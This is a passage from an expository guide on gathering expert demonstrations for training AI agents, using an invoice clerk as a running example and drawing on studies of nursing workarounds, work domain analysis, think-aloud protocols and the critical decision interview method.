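In many hospitals, nurses scan barcodes on the package and the patient's wristband before giving a drug. Software compares them with the prescription and raises an alert if the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five hospitals that used such systems. They watched nurses at work, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed computer logs, and found 15 types of workaround with 31 probable causes.

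Some nurses fixed copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, carts or scanners, or wore them on their belts. Others carried pre-scanned drugs for several patients on one cart. They often had practical reasons. Patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, batteries had run out, and some computer carts did not fit into patients' rooms. A nurse might also want to avoid waking a patient just to scan a wristband.

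A map of the ward's work would link scanning the wristband up to confirming the patient's identity. The software also accepts a scan of a copy on the doorframe, which keeps the round on schedule and lets the patient sleep but doesn't confirm who is in the bed. The two scans could look the same in a log.

Koppel and colleagues also counted overrides, in which a nurse records a drug as given without a confirming scan. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses did this for 10.3% of 307,698 drug administrations and overrode alerts for 4.2% of the patients they charted. These figures don't measure how often workarounds were harmful, because a nurse who can't scan a torn label may still read it carefully, and a scan of a copied barcode may not appear as an override.

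The software made nurses give a reason for every override. In 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides that the researchers could classify, the recorded reason was only that the barcode would not scan, with no indication of whether the label, the scanner or something else was at fault. So collecting a reason for each step doesn't guarantee useful reasons.

Direct observation gives a higher count. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals and compare their work with the official procedures. Nurses used at least one workaround in 3,633 of 5,793 administrations, or 62.7%. Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, were the largest group, at 36% of all workarounds. An earlier analysis of the same data linked workarounds with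 medication errors.

In the Dutch study, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, and 3.6 times as high in the evening round as in the morning. The nurses' experience made no significant difference. If other professions are similar, a developer can't keep workarounds out of the data by recording only senior staff. Algorithms that treat the majority's behaviour as correct would not remove a common workaround either. Unless the recordings show how busy people were, an agent might learn a shortcut that people take under pressure and use it when there is no pressure.

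Even researchers who study workarounds can't always recognize one from behaviour alone. The review *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings* had to look at the causes some studies gave before deciding whether a behaviour counted. It classed skipping a patient's wristband check as a workaround where the time the check took was a suggested barrier to giving the drug.

### Would another analyst draw the same map?

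If two analysts drew different maps of the invoice office, they could sort the clerk's steps differently. In *Validating Methods in Cognitive Engineering*, Bisantz, Burns and Roth (2002) compared their work domain analyses of two similar naval combat vessels. The maps were alike in scope and content but differed in whether they used one model or several for the ship and its surroundings, whether they included sensors, and how they described abstract functions and constraints. Burns, Bisantz and Roth (2004) later compared models of two military command systems in *Lessons from a comparison of work domain models*. They attributed some of the differences to scope and level of detail, and others to more basic choices about how to model a system.

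This is moderately encouraging. But the comparison can't give a rate of agreement for ordinary analysts, because specialists in the method drew the maps, and the maps described similar systems rather than the same one. The disagreement about abstract constraints is also a concern, because these constraints explain many of the clerk's steps. An analyst who lists "someone can undo a mistake" among the office's values will find a purpose for the wait until three, while one who doesn't will call it a candidate habit.

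Analysts can also test a map against real events. Naikar and colleagues describe a case in which naval experts worked through a training scenario and marked which parts of a map they used at each step. The experts mentioned no constraint that the map could not handle. In another case, analysts checked their map of a petrochemical plant against a past incident that nobody had foreseen. They could explain the incident satisfactorily using the map, but they also identified several possible improvements to it.

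Tests like these are good at finding missing entries but often miss unnecessary ones. A map that listed every conceivable purpose would pass, yet it could be used to justify everything the clerk does. In 2005, Naikar and colleagues wrote that they had no empirical evidence that their procedure produced valid and reliable maps.

Analysts disagree about the levels. Rasmussen came to believe that five were necessary and sufficient, while Vicente saw no reason to expect the same five in every workplace. Some published maps have only three or four levels, and many analysts seem to define the levels differently. Stricter definitions would help analysts agree but would probably fit fewer kinds of work, since a definition of "process" exact enough for a steam boiler would be little use for describing an approval.

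### Rules that come from people

The laws of physics set most of the limits in a power plant, so an analyst can work out how much pressure a pipe will bear without asking the staff. In an office, most limits come from policies, laws, conventions and people's intentions. Naikar and colleagues, following Rasmussen, place offices and hospitals near the middle of a scale between these two kinds of constraint. At the opposite end from power plants are systems such as public websites, whose users all have their own goals. An analyst can map these systems only in very general terms, if at all.

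For an office, the list of constraints includes the staff's accepted rules of conduct. If every clerk types initials into file names, and new clerks learn to do the same, an analyst may well record the habit as a rule. The map then shows a purpose for the habit, so shared habits are as hard for the developer to identify as they are from recordings alone.

One safeguard is to ask who outside the team would object if the clerks stopped following a rule. An auditor would object if large payments no longer had a second approver. If nobody can name a person, law or machine that depends on the initials, the rule is probably a custom. Some limits in an office are as firm as physical ones. For example, a clerk can't change the deadline enforced by the bank's computer.

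### What a map costs

Rasmussen and colleagues called the analysis "lengthy and costly" in 1990. Cummings, Tappan and Mikkelsen (2013), in *One Work Analysis, Two Domains*, likewise describe extensive interviews, document reviews and observation, and look for ways to generalize an analysis from one field to another. Smaller efforts are possible. *Modeling the Implementation Context of a Telemedicine Service* describes a map of a surgical telemedicine service that was built from interviews and reviewed by two surgeons and a project manager. Naikar and colleagues also allow a team with little time to stop after a first draft based on documents and general observation.

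The effort of mapping the work seems more reasonable when a firm plans to record many people, because the map doesn't describe any one clerk and can serve for all of them. Much of it should also remain valid after the software changes, since the firm will still want to avoid paying a thief.

Language models could do some of the drafting. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton tried Google's Bard and Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT on a related method for mapping a system's functions, and saw opportunities for safety analysts. In *From Checklists to Chatbots*, researchers had Claude Opus 4.1 assess the risk of human error in accidents at a nuclear plant. Two experts in the assessment method reviewed the result, which showed substantial knowledge of the field. Models have improved a great deal since then. But neither test involved work domain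 analysis, and even with a model well trained in accounting, someone would still have to supply details such as whether this firm's auditors read the clerk's initials.

A developer can also work upward from the recordings. *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows* (2026) presents WorkflowView, in which a language model first describes a series of logged actions in plain language and then infers the broader activity. This might reduce thousands of the clerk's clicks to a readable list of activities, which would help the developer find the steps to ask about. But it wouldn't replace the map, because two halves of a split payment could both appear as "pays a supplier", and a precaution that nobody took during the recordings would not appear.

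### What the map leaves out

A map of the office includes the supplier's file and the telephone, but not the unfamiliar letterhead that makes the clerk suspicious enough to call. The map covers what is there for anyone to use, so it leaves out cues that an expert has learned to notice. An agent trained using only the map might learn how to call a supplier but not when.

A missing purpose is more dangerous, because it can make a vital step look like idle time. If the analyst works mainly from manuals written before the firm received its first forged invoice, the map might have rows for paying on time and avoiding duplicates, but none for detecting impostors. The clerk's call to a supplier would then not be linked to any purpose on the map. A developer already inclined to cut those few minutes of silence would have a carefully prepared document that seemed to support the cut.

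The developer should keep a step with no link in the data until someone has asked the clerk about it in an interview and, if doubt remains, tested it by changing the situation. Before the interview, it's worth reading the firm's records of past fraud and costly mistakes, because they may show that one of these happened when somebody skipped a step that looks pointless in an ordinary month.

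## Choosing whom and what to record, and what to tell them

Once the developer has mapped the office's purposes, they decide which clerks to record, on which invoices, and with what instructions. These decisions affect which habits end up in the data, and they are hard to correct later because a recording of ordinary invoices can't show what the clerk would have done with a forged one.

### Whom to record

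One way to find a good clerk is to look at her results, such as how many of her payments went to the wrong account, went out twice or arrived late. This works for common mistakes but not for rare ones. Suppose four clerks share the work equally and the office receives one forged invoice a year. A clerk who never telephones a supplier to check an invoice has a three-in-four chance of finishing the year with a clean record, and she will probably look faster than her colleagues.

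The other clerks may know better whom to record, so the developer can ask each of them separately whom they would go to with an invoice that looked wrong. Asking who is best at the job is less useful, since people may name whoever is quickest or most senior. But colleagues share the office's customs. A team that thinks splitting payments is normal may recommend someone who does it all the time, so it's worth asking an auditor as well.

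Years of service are the easiest measure to look up, but also the weakest. In the Dutch hospital study, nurses' experience made no significant difference to how often they used workarounds. Some experience is necessary, because a clerk who has never seen a forged invoice may not know how to catch one. After that, more years give her more practice but also more time to settle into a routine.

Repetition also makes a routine harder to describe. Ericsson and Simon (1980) note in *Verbal Reports as Data* that thought processes tend to become automatic with repetition, leaving few or no intermediate steps to report. A clerk with twenty years' service may therefore do the bank check perfectly but have little to say about how.

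Expertise researchers distinguish routine skill from adaptive expertise, which includes noticing when a familiar procedure doesn't fit and working out another. Gamborg, Mehlsen and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical decision-making and adaptive expertise in residency*, use this idea to study junior doctors, and warn that novices may copy routine practices without thinking. To look for adaptive expertise, the developer could ask each candidate about a time she departed from how she usually handles an invoice. A candidate who can describe the invoice and what was different about it is a promising choice.

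### Which cases to record

Routine invoices are best for seeing habits, because the clerk repeats the same steps with few interruptions, but they are poor for seeing precautions. Three of the clerk's 200 monthly invoices carry changed bank details. If the developer records 50 invoices at random, there is a 42% chance of missing all three. It's better to list the kinds of case that matter, using the map and the firm's records of past mistakes, and keep recording until there are several of each.

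Cases that are too rare to wait for can be staged. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divides the methods of knowledge elicitation into analysing an expert's usual tasks, interviewing the expert, and setting contrived tasks that can reveal reasoning without asking about it. A contrived task for an accounts clerk would be to process invoices, one of them forged, in a practice copy of the accounting system. The clerk should know that some practice invoices may be forged, but not which ones. She will probably be more suspicious than usual, so the exercise is better evidence of how she checks an invoice than of how often she would think to check one.

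Recordings of difficult cases also show what an expert gives up first when she can't do everything she normally does. If the clerk has 60 invoices waiting on the last day of the month and stops updating her private spreadsheet but still checks every account number, she probably considers the check more important.

But a step that people drop under pressure may still be useful. The Dutch nurses used more workarounds on busier wards, and the steps they skipped were there to protect patients. The steps the clerk drops first show her priorities, which may differ from the firm's. The developer should also record how many invoices were waiting, to make it easy to tell her month-end shortcuts from her normal routine.

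### Working as usual or showing someone how

A developer can ask the clerk to work as she normally would or to show someone how the work is done. The two instructions lead to different behaviour, even on the same task. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of the difference and two experiments that test it.

In their model, a person who is showing a task thinks about what an observer would conclude from each possible course of action. The observer sees a sequence of actions *j* and estimates the probability of each possible reward function *R*, assuming that the person is simply doing the task. The person then chooses *j* with a probability proportional to

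P(*R* | *j*)^α

where *R* is the true reward function and α sets how strongly she favours informative actions.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of someone showing whether walking on the grass is allowed. Suppose the pavement is just as quick. If grass is allowed, a person who is simply crossing uses each half the time. If it isn't, she always uses the pavement. An initially undecided observer who sees her on the pavement assigns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third, to grass being allowed. If the observer sees her on the grass, the probability is 1. Someone who wants to show that grass is allowed therefore walks on it 1/(1 + 1/3) = 75% of the time with α = 1, and 90% of the time with α = 2.

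In their first experiment, Ho and colleagues used a small grid with three possible goals and told all 59 participants where the reward was. Participants in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching it, while those in the "Show" group earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, one route made it clearer where the person was heading. The Show group took this route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the Do group.

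The second experiment had 58 participants and a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or lost the player two points. Participants knew which colours were safe, and the Show group also knew that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid. The Do group took efficient routes to the goal. The Show group visited a wider variety of safe colours and revisited tiles far more often, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10. The two groups earned about the same number of points.

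Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of recordings to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. It recovered the true rewards more accurately from the Show group's recordings, even though it was given no information that those people were trying to teach.

Human learners benefit too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants 464 demonstrations from the coloured-tile task and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for demonstrations from the Show group. For instance, if people were right 75% of the time after watching someone do the task, they would be right about 82% of the time after watching someone show it. Telling observers that the demonstrator was trying to communicate raised the odds less, by a factor of 1.14.

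In a simulation with artificial tutors, *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022) found that a learner consistently learned faster from a tutor that avoided ambiguous demonstrations. But a survey, *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), found relatively little research on how a teacher's intent and narration affect what agents learn from demonstrations.

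### What each instruction does to habits

If the clerk works as usual, the recording will contain her spreadsheet, her initials and her split payments. It will also contain ordinary slips and the ways she recovers from them. OpenCUA, a collection of recorded computer tasks, deliberately includes such slips and recoveries.

If she shows a new colleague how to approve an invoice, she will probably leave out some things she regards as personal habits. She may also hold the two account numbers side by side longer than she needs to, so that the colleague notices the comparison. This is a guess based on the grid experiments, whose participants had learned the game minutes earlier and had no long-standing habits to drop. Even with the change of instruction, she would keep a habit she believes is important, whether or not she is right.

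Showing can also add steps that the work doesn't need. The extra loops on the grid helped an algorithm infer rewards, but behavioural cloning would copy them. An agent cloned from a clerk's recordings might open the supplier's file three times because the clerk did so to make a point. So recordings of ordinary work are the safer source of actions for the agent to copy, while a few recordings of the same kinds of case under the "show" instruction can help explain those actions.

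The developer can compare the two sets. If a step appears in the expert's ordinary work but not when she is showing a colleague, it may be a personal habit or a workaround she would rather not pass on. A step that appears only when she is showing a colleague may be for the colleague's benefit, or part of the official procedure that she normally skips. Either difference is worth asking her about. The ordinary recordings should come first, because explaining the job may make her think about how she does it.

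The developer should label each recording with the instruction the clerk received, though she may not have followed it. When Milli and Dragan reanalysed the coloured-tile data, the model of teaching fit only 70% of the Show group better than the model of simply doing the task. For both groups, an algorithm that assumed people were teaching did worse than one that took their actions at face value, although the difference was not statistically significant for the Show group. A developer who isn't sure how a recording came about should therefore treat it as ordinary work.

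### Teaching people to demonstrate

A demonstrator can do the task correctly and still be hard to learn from. *Training Humans to Teach Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2026) describes simulations in which every demonstration succeeded, but variation in the path, grip angle or timing lowered the trained robot's success rate by an average of 70 percentage points.

The researchers then trained ten novices with a headset that displayed a target path, grip and speed, while ten others practised the same tasks without it. Both groups then recorded 30 demonstrations of each task without guidance. Robots that learned from the trained group did better than those that learned from the other group, by 63 percentage points on average at handling blocks and by 55 points on a longer task. Two months later, the trained group still led by 24 points on an obstacle task and 39 points on picking up fruit. *Training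 People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) reported an earlier experiment in which guidance for novices improved robot learning by 89% on the skill they practised and by 70% on skills they hadn't practised.

These are large gains, but they come from teaching people a way of moving that suits the robot, so we can't learn from the experiments which parts of an expert's own routine matter. For an office, the most useful lesson may be about information the agent can't see. A clerk who knows a regular supplier's account number by heart can check it without opening the file, and the recording won't show the check. Asking her to open the file every time changes her routine slightly, but it puts the comparison on the screen, where an agent can learn it.

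### What being watched may do to workarounds

A clerk who splits payments to avoid waiting for a second approver may stop during the month she knows her employer is recording her. The developer would then have cleaner training data but would not learn that the wait is long enough for people to evade it. If the agent later faced the same delay, nobody would have thought about what it should do.

There is some evidence that an audience affects people, though none of it concerns workarounds directly. Choi and Arguello (2026), in *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, had 44 people think aloud while searching the web with a researcher in the room. Three said afterwards that they had felt self-conscious, and one had taken the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians' diagnoses,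 warns that a listening researcher could lead people to give more socially acceptable responses.

However, people still use workarounds when they are being watched. The Dutch nurses used them in most drug administrations even with an observer beside them. People may not hide a shortcut that everyone on the ward takes, but they have more reason to hide one that could get them fired, and splitting payments might well do that.

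Before recording begins, the firm should decide what it will do about broken rules and tell the clerks. It probably can't promise to ignore fraud, but it can promise not to discipline anyone for a shortcut discovered only through the recordings. The developer can also compare the recorded month with earlier payment records. If pairs of payments just under the limit were common in spring and disappear when recording starts, the clerk has changed her behaviour.

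### Thinking aloud

The developer can also ask the clerk to think aloud, saying what passes through her mind while she works. According to Ericsson and Simon, this is likely to be reliable when people report what they are currently paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. The effect of talking depends on how much extra thinking the instruction requires.

Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalization. At Level 1, a person says aloud words that are already in her mind, such as an account number she is repeating to herself. At Level 2, she puts a non-verbal thought into words, such as noticing that the letterhead looks wrong. Neither level requires her to attend to anything new. At Level 3, she has to select certain thoughts or produce new ones, as when someone asks for her reasons. Ericsson and Simon predict that talking changes the thought process only when the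 instruction calls for information the person wouldn't otherwise attend to.

This rules out some natural requests. "Tell me why you're doing that" is Level 3, because the clerk may not have been thinking of a reason. Asking her to describe her clicks can be Level 3 too, since people often pay no attention to their own movements and have to start observing themselves to describe them. The researcher can instead ask her to say whatever comes to mind without explaining it. If she falls silent, the researcher says only "please keep talking".

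People need practice to say what they are thinking without explaining why. Gamborg and colleagues gave junior doctors a short practice session on preparing for a patient, and corrected them whenever they gave a reason for a thought instead of the thought itself.

Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) did a meta-analysis of 94 studies to find out whether thinking aloud changes performance. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found no effect when people only said what they were thinking, but performance improved when people also had to give information such as explanations. The review adds that the effect of plain thinking aloud may depend on the task. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023), which had 201 participants in two studies, found that thinking aloud didn't disrupt performance on a reasoning test.

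If having to justify each step improves an expert's performance, the recording no longer shows how the expert normally works. A clerk, for example, might notice that nobody reads her spreadsheet and stop filling it in.

The studies that found no effect measured performance, so they don't show whether thinking aloud changes an expert's idiosyncrasies. The clerk could drop all of hers while thinking aloud and perform just as well, since they don't affect performance. One of Choi and Arguello's participants said that describing her approach "made me second guess why I was doing it that way", although the instructions hadn't asked for reasons. The simplest check is to compare the clerk's steps in silent and think-aloud sessions.

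Thinking aloud also slows people down. MeasuringU, a research firm, reports in *10 Key Takeaways from the Latest Research on Thinking Aloud* that people took about 20% longer to complete tasks across ten usability studies, and were slower in nine of the ten. If an invoice normally takes ten minutes, 200 invoices would take nearly seven extra hours. The time stamps would also no longer reflect the clerk's normal pace, so it makes sense to use the method on a small sample.

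What she doesn't mention can also be informative. According to *Temporal Assessment of Self-Regulated Learning by Mining Students' Think-Aloud Protocols*, a long silence may mean that the activity is highly automatic or that the person is working too hard to talk. The screen recording can help distinguish the two. If the clerk types her initials quickly without a word, she probably does it automatically, but if she stares at an invoice for a minute, she is probably thinking. Silence is therefore a clue to habit, but it can't show whether the habit matters, because she may do the bank check as silently as she types her initials.

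### Replaying the recording afterwards

The clerk can't think aloud while she is on the phone to a supplier, and some work moves too quickly for anyone to describe as they do it. In these cases, the developer can record the work without commentary, then play the video back to the expert and ask what she was thinking at each point. This leaves the work undisturbed and preserves its timing.

Gamborg and colleagues used a related method in an emergency department, with a written transcript instead of a video. The doctors said what they were thinking while they treated a patient, and the interviewer asked afterwards for thoughts they couldn't voice in front of the patient. In a second interview, the doctors read the transcript and added their reasons. This separated the thoughts from the explanations, so the request for reasons couldn't affect the treatment. But the second interview took place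 16 days later on average, and 44 days later in one case, which is a long time to remember why they asked a particular question.

Ericsson and Simon point out that people remember little of their thinking after a long series of similar tasks, and that a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" leads them to piece together an answer. The developer should therefore replay a few specific episodes on the same day, and ask what the clerk noticed and thought before asking why she acted. During a replay, she may also explain what she sees on the screen as any viewer might, so the developer should note which remarks she presents as memories, though those may not be reliable either.

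### A recording sheet for the invoice office

The sheet below puts these choices together for one clerk. The flagged moments are the starting point for the interview that follows.

| Cases | Instruction | What to capture | Moments to flag for the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ordinary invoices | Work as usual, in silence | Screen, clicks, keystrokes and times | Steps with no purpose on the map, such as the initials |
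| 10 more ordinary invoices | Say what comes to mind, without explaining it | The same, plus her voice | Any cue she mentions; steps she takes in silence |
| All invoices with changed bank details over three months, plus two forged ones in a practice system | Work as usual, in silence; replay the same day | The number she dials and where she found it | What made her suspicious; what would have reassured her |
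| Payments above her approval limit | Work as usual, after hearing the firm's policy on broken rules | How long the second approver takes | Split payments; long waits |
| The last two working days of the month | Work as usual, in silence | How many invoices are waiting | Steps she drops or shortens |
| One case of each kind, after all the others | Show a new colleague how to do it | Screen and voice | Steps she adds or leaves out |

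## Interviewing the expert about a difficult case: the critical decision method

After reviewing the recordings, the developer has a list of moments to ask the clerk about. The critical decision method is a well-established way to interview an expert by going through one difficult real incident several times, with set questions about cues, goals and options. Its inventors wanted to know how experts handle emergencies, so the developer needs to adapt the questions somewhat to find out why the clerk types her initials.

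### From wartime aviation to fire commanders

The method descends from the critical incident technique, which collects workers' accounts of particular events instead of general descriptions of a job. The psychologist John Flanagan published the technique in 1954. According to *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research*, he drew on work in the US Army Air Forces' aviation psychology programme during the Second World War.

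In the 1980s, Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco turned this idea into a more detailed interview while studying fire commanders for the US Army Research Institute, as Klein's *Critical Decision Method* recounts. Klein (2008) explains in *Naturalistic Decision Making* that he and like-minded researchers went into the field to find out how people make hard decisions with little time and unclear goals. Decision theorists of the time usually started from a formal model and looked for ways people fell short of it.

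Experienced fire commanders rarely reported considering more than one option. In the formal model of decision-making, they would list every option, estimate the value and probability of each outcome, and pick the option with the best expected result. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, explain the difference with a model in which decisions begin with recognition. When a commander recognizes a fire as typical of a kind he has met before, he knows what he can achieve, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do. If he has no time, he does the usual thing, but if he has a little, he imagines doing it first. When he foresees a problem, he changes the plan or moves on to the next most typical action, and he stops at the first one that will work.

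In one example, a commander had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass. He considered three pieces of equipment one at a time, without comparing them with each other. He thought of the usual harness and realized it wouldn't work, then rejected another standard piece of equipment, and then thought of a ladder belt, which he used.

If this is how experts decide, it is harder to tell intent from habit. In both cases, a familiar situation brings an action to mind, so an expert who says "I just knew what to do" may be describing either. An expert who can't name an alternative isn't necessarily acting from habit, because even a good commander may never have thought of one. But in Klein and MacGregor's model, recognition also brings a goal and an expectation. An expert who is acting on these should notice when the situation doesn't fit them and change the action, while an expert acting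 from habit would carry on. The interviewer therefore needs to find out what would have made the expert act differently.

### The four passes

The interview usually lasts one and a half to two hours and goes through the incident four times, according to Harenčárová's *Structured Analysis of Critical Decision Method Data*.

The expert picks a real event in which she made the main decisions. Klein and MacGregor look for cases that someone less experienced might have handled badly, and for cases in which the expert made a mistake. They prefer events from the previous three months, though they found that memory for critical incidents seemed good even after a year or more. The expert tells the whole story, and the interviewer interrupts only to clear something up. The interviewer may then retell it in the expert's own words so that she can correct it.

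To build a timeline, the interviewer and the expert put the events in order and note what the expert learned, decided and did. Klein and MacGregor often had firefighters draw a map too. For office work, the recording shows what was on screen and when. If a clerk remembers phoning a supplier before opening the supplier's file, but the log shows that the file was opened first, the interviewer can ask about the difference.

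The timeline also marks decision points, the moments when someone could reasonably have done something else. A moment counts even if the expert never considered an alternative, so the interviewer can ask about the clerk's automatic steps as well as the ones she agonized over.

In the **deepening** step, the interviewer returns to each decision point and asks what the expert noticed, how she interpreted it and what she wanted to achieve. Changes of goal deserve particular attention, such as when a fire commander realizes that he can't put a fire out and must clear the building instead.

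In the last pass, the interviewer asks how the incident might have gone if, for example, a cue had been missing or a beginner had been in charge. In a study of wildland firefighters, Klein and MacGregor found it especially useful to ask what might have happened if the commander had not taken an action. The answers revealed what he had expected and why he had acted.

### Which questions bear on intent and which on habit

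The table adapts Klein and MacGregor's questions to the invoice office. They designed them to describe expertise, not to separate intent from habit, so the table's interpretations of the answers are inferences.

| Topic | Question for the clerk | What the answer may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Cues | What did you see or hear that made you do this? | A step that depends on a cue probably serves a goal; "I always do it" fits both a habit and a precaution |
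| Goals | What did you want to achieve at that point? | Intent, though it is easy to supply a respectable goal afterwards |
| Options | What else could you have done, and why didn't you? | A reason for rejecting an alternative points to intent; having no alternative proves little |
| Awareness | Did you know that you were making a decision? | "No" points to an automatic step, which may still be necessary |
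| Analogues | Did this remind you of an earlier case? | The event that started a habit, and whether the danger still exists |
| Typical errors | What would a new clerk have done, and what would have gone wrong? | A likely error points to a task-relevant step; a harmless difference points to an idiosyncrasy |
| Omission | What would have happened if you had skipped it? | Whether the result depends on the step, at least in her opinion |

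An expert's memory of a similar case can explain a step that otherwise looks odd. At one fire, a commander ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when its supports burned away. A recording of the order would not have shown this reason.

The question about a new clerk needs its second half because what a beginner would do differently doesn't separate the expert's intent from habit. A beginner wouldn't wait until three to release a payment, but she wouldn't add the expert's initials to file names either. The expert is also guessing what a beginner would do, and interviews with beginners can check that guess. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (1995) included both groups, with 14 nurses whose managers had nominated them as experts and five who had worked in neonatal intensive care for one to three years.

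### An invented interview about the 3 p.m. rule

In this invented interview, the clerk chose a day when she nearly overpaid a packaging supplier. She approved the invoice at eleven and released the payment at ten past three. At four, the warehouse told her that half the delivery had been sent back, so she recalled the payment.

The interviewer asks why the invoice waited four hours. "I don't release anything before three," the clerk says. Her answer gives a rule but doesn't explain it, so the interviewer asks what she had noticed about this invoice. She says she had noticed nothing and had put it on the afternoon pile with the others.

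If the interview stopped there, the developer would probably label the wait a habit. But the interviewer goes on to ask whether the day reminded her of another one. She remembers releasing a payment at 10 a.m. one day three years ago and spotting a wrong account number after lunch. The money had already gone, and it took six weeks to get it back. She explains that payments released after 3 p.m. stay at the bank overnight, so she can still stop them.

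The interviewer asks the expert what a new clerk would have done with the packaging invoice. She says, "Paid it at eleven, and then spent a month asking for a refund." The interviewer asks what she would do if the bank moved its deadline to five, and she says, "I'd wait until five, I suppose." The interviewer then asks whether she would hold a payment if the supplier was about to stop deliveries. She says no, she would ask a colleague to check the invoice and then pay it in the morning.

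| Cue | Goal | Action | Alternative | When it would not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice before the bank's 3 p.m. deadline | Leave time to stop a mistaken payment | Release it after three | Release it at once | The supplier is about to stop deliveries, or the bank no longer holds late payments overnight |
| A message from the warehouse that goods have gone back | Pay only for what the firm kept | Recall the payment | Let it go and ask for a refund | The money has already left the bank |

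An agent trained on the log alone might learn to act at three o'clock. The table connects the action to the bank's deadline and lists two exceptions that did not occur during the recorded month.

The reason the clerk gave may not be why she waits. She didn't think about recalling payments when she put the invoice on the pile, and she may have worked out a reason because somebody asked for one. The bank can confirm its deadline, and a later test can check whether she would wait until five.

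### What the interviews have found

The method's best-known results come from neonatal intensive care. Beth Crandall, a colleague of Klein's, and her co-workers interviewed nurses who cared for premature and very ill newborns. The nurses described real cases, and the interviewers went back through each one to find the cues behind the nurse's judgment. Some of the cues the nurses gave for infection were missing from the literature of the time.

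Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, reports that an independent group of nurses then judged the results accurate, useful and specific. The results also covered parts of nursing expertise that existing training materials left out.

This is good evidence that interviews can recover what a recording misses. A camera on the ward might film a nurse looking at a baby and then calling a doctor, but the footage couldn't show which detail worried her. The second group's agreement also makes it less likely that the cues were one nurse's idiosyncrasies. However, nurses who train and work together can share a mistaken belief. To find out which cues indicate infection, researchers would have to compare the cues with what later happened to the babies.

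Klein and MacGregor describe a similar project with paramedics, who helped produce a list of cues for recognizing heart attack victims before the standard symptoms appeared. The list became the basis of a training video. More recently, Militello and her colleagues used critical decision interviews to design a children's hospital's training on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She reports that the training improved both recognition of sepsis and patient outcomes.

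All three projects set out to help people, who can look for a cue once they know about it. If the clerk became suspicious because the supplier's accountant sounded unfamiliar on the phone, writing this down won't help an agent that handles only documents. The developer would have to give the agent access to the call or have it pass such invoices to a person.

Interviews can also show that planned automation doesn't suit a job. Klein and MacGregor gave case studies of data analysts' expertise to a sponsor who was considering an expert system, a program that reasons from rules drawn from experts. After reading them, the sponsor dropped the project.

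### Turning a transcript into data

Harenčárová notes that a two-hour interview often produces 20 to 30 pages of transcript. Because the conversation returns to each event several times, the cue for a decision may be on page 3 and the goal on page 19. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, points out that the two main publications that introduced the method give little guidance on how to analyze the transcripts.

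Harenčárová demonstrates an analysis procedure that Wong proposed. The analyst first charts the information, decisions and actions in order, then writes a short summary that connects them. The analyst next makes a table of the decisions, with their cues, reasons and goals, and picks out the points that matter for the study. After doing the same for other incidents, the analyst compares the results.

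Her example is an ambulance crew called to a retirement home where a man was choking. The crew took the resuscitation kit and left the transport equipment behind. The table lists their reason (the extra equipment would have slowed them down) separately from their goal (to reach him quickly with everything they needed).

The clerk's reason is also distinct from her goal. She waits until three because the bank holds late payments overnight, and her goal is to be able to undo a mistake. If the bank starts sending payments immediately at all hours, she no longer has a reason to wait, but she still needs a way to undo mistakes. The agent should then stop waiting, and the firm should look for another way to catch mistakes.

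Analysts also have to agree on what an expert meant. In Harenčárová's study of nine paramedics, two people labelled the types of uncertainty in each account and the strategies the paramedics used to deal with it. They labelled one interview together and the rest separately, then settled their differences by discussion. She measured their agreement before the discussion using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement expected by chance. For all three sets of labels, alpha was above 0.617, which she treats as the lowest acceptable value.

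That level of agreement is adequate but not high, even though the coders had an established list of categories to choose from. Deciding whether the clerk's answer describes a purpose or an excuse could easily be harder. A developer should have two people separately label at least some of the transcripts. Otherwise, one analyst's opinion of the clerk's habits will go into the training data unchecked.

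### Do experts tell the same story twice?

In 1998, Robert Hoffman, Beth Crandall and Nigel Shadbolt reviewed the evidence on the method's reliability. According to Militello, they cited research by Taynor and colleagues in which people described their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview, and studies in which separate coders agreed about the data.

So the accounts seem fairly stable, and an interviewer who returned in the autumn would probably hear much the same story as in the spring. But this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because people have often thought about and discussed such incidents since, as Klein and MacGregor note. Someone who has told a story a dozen times will probably tell it consistently, even if she got part of it wrong the first time. The clerk might explain her spreadsheet the same way every year, even if that was never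 her real reason.

Critical incidents are also the ones people remember best. The clerk might not be able to repeat her account of an ordinary invoice five months later, so for routine work the interviewer needs the recording and should ask soon afterward.

### A lighter version for people who aren't researchers

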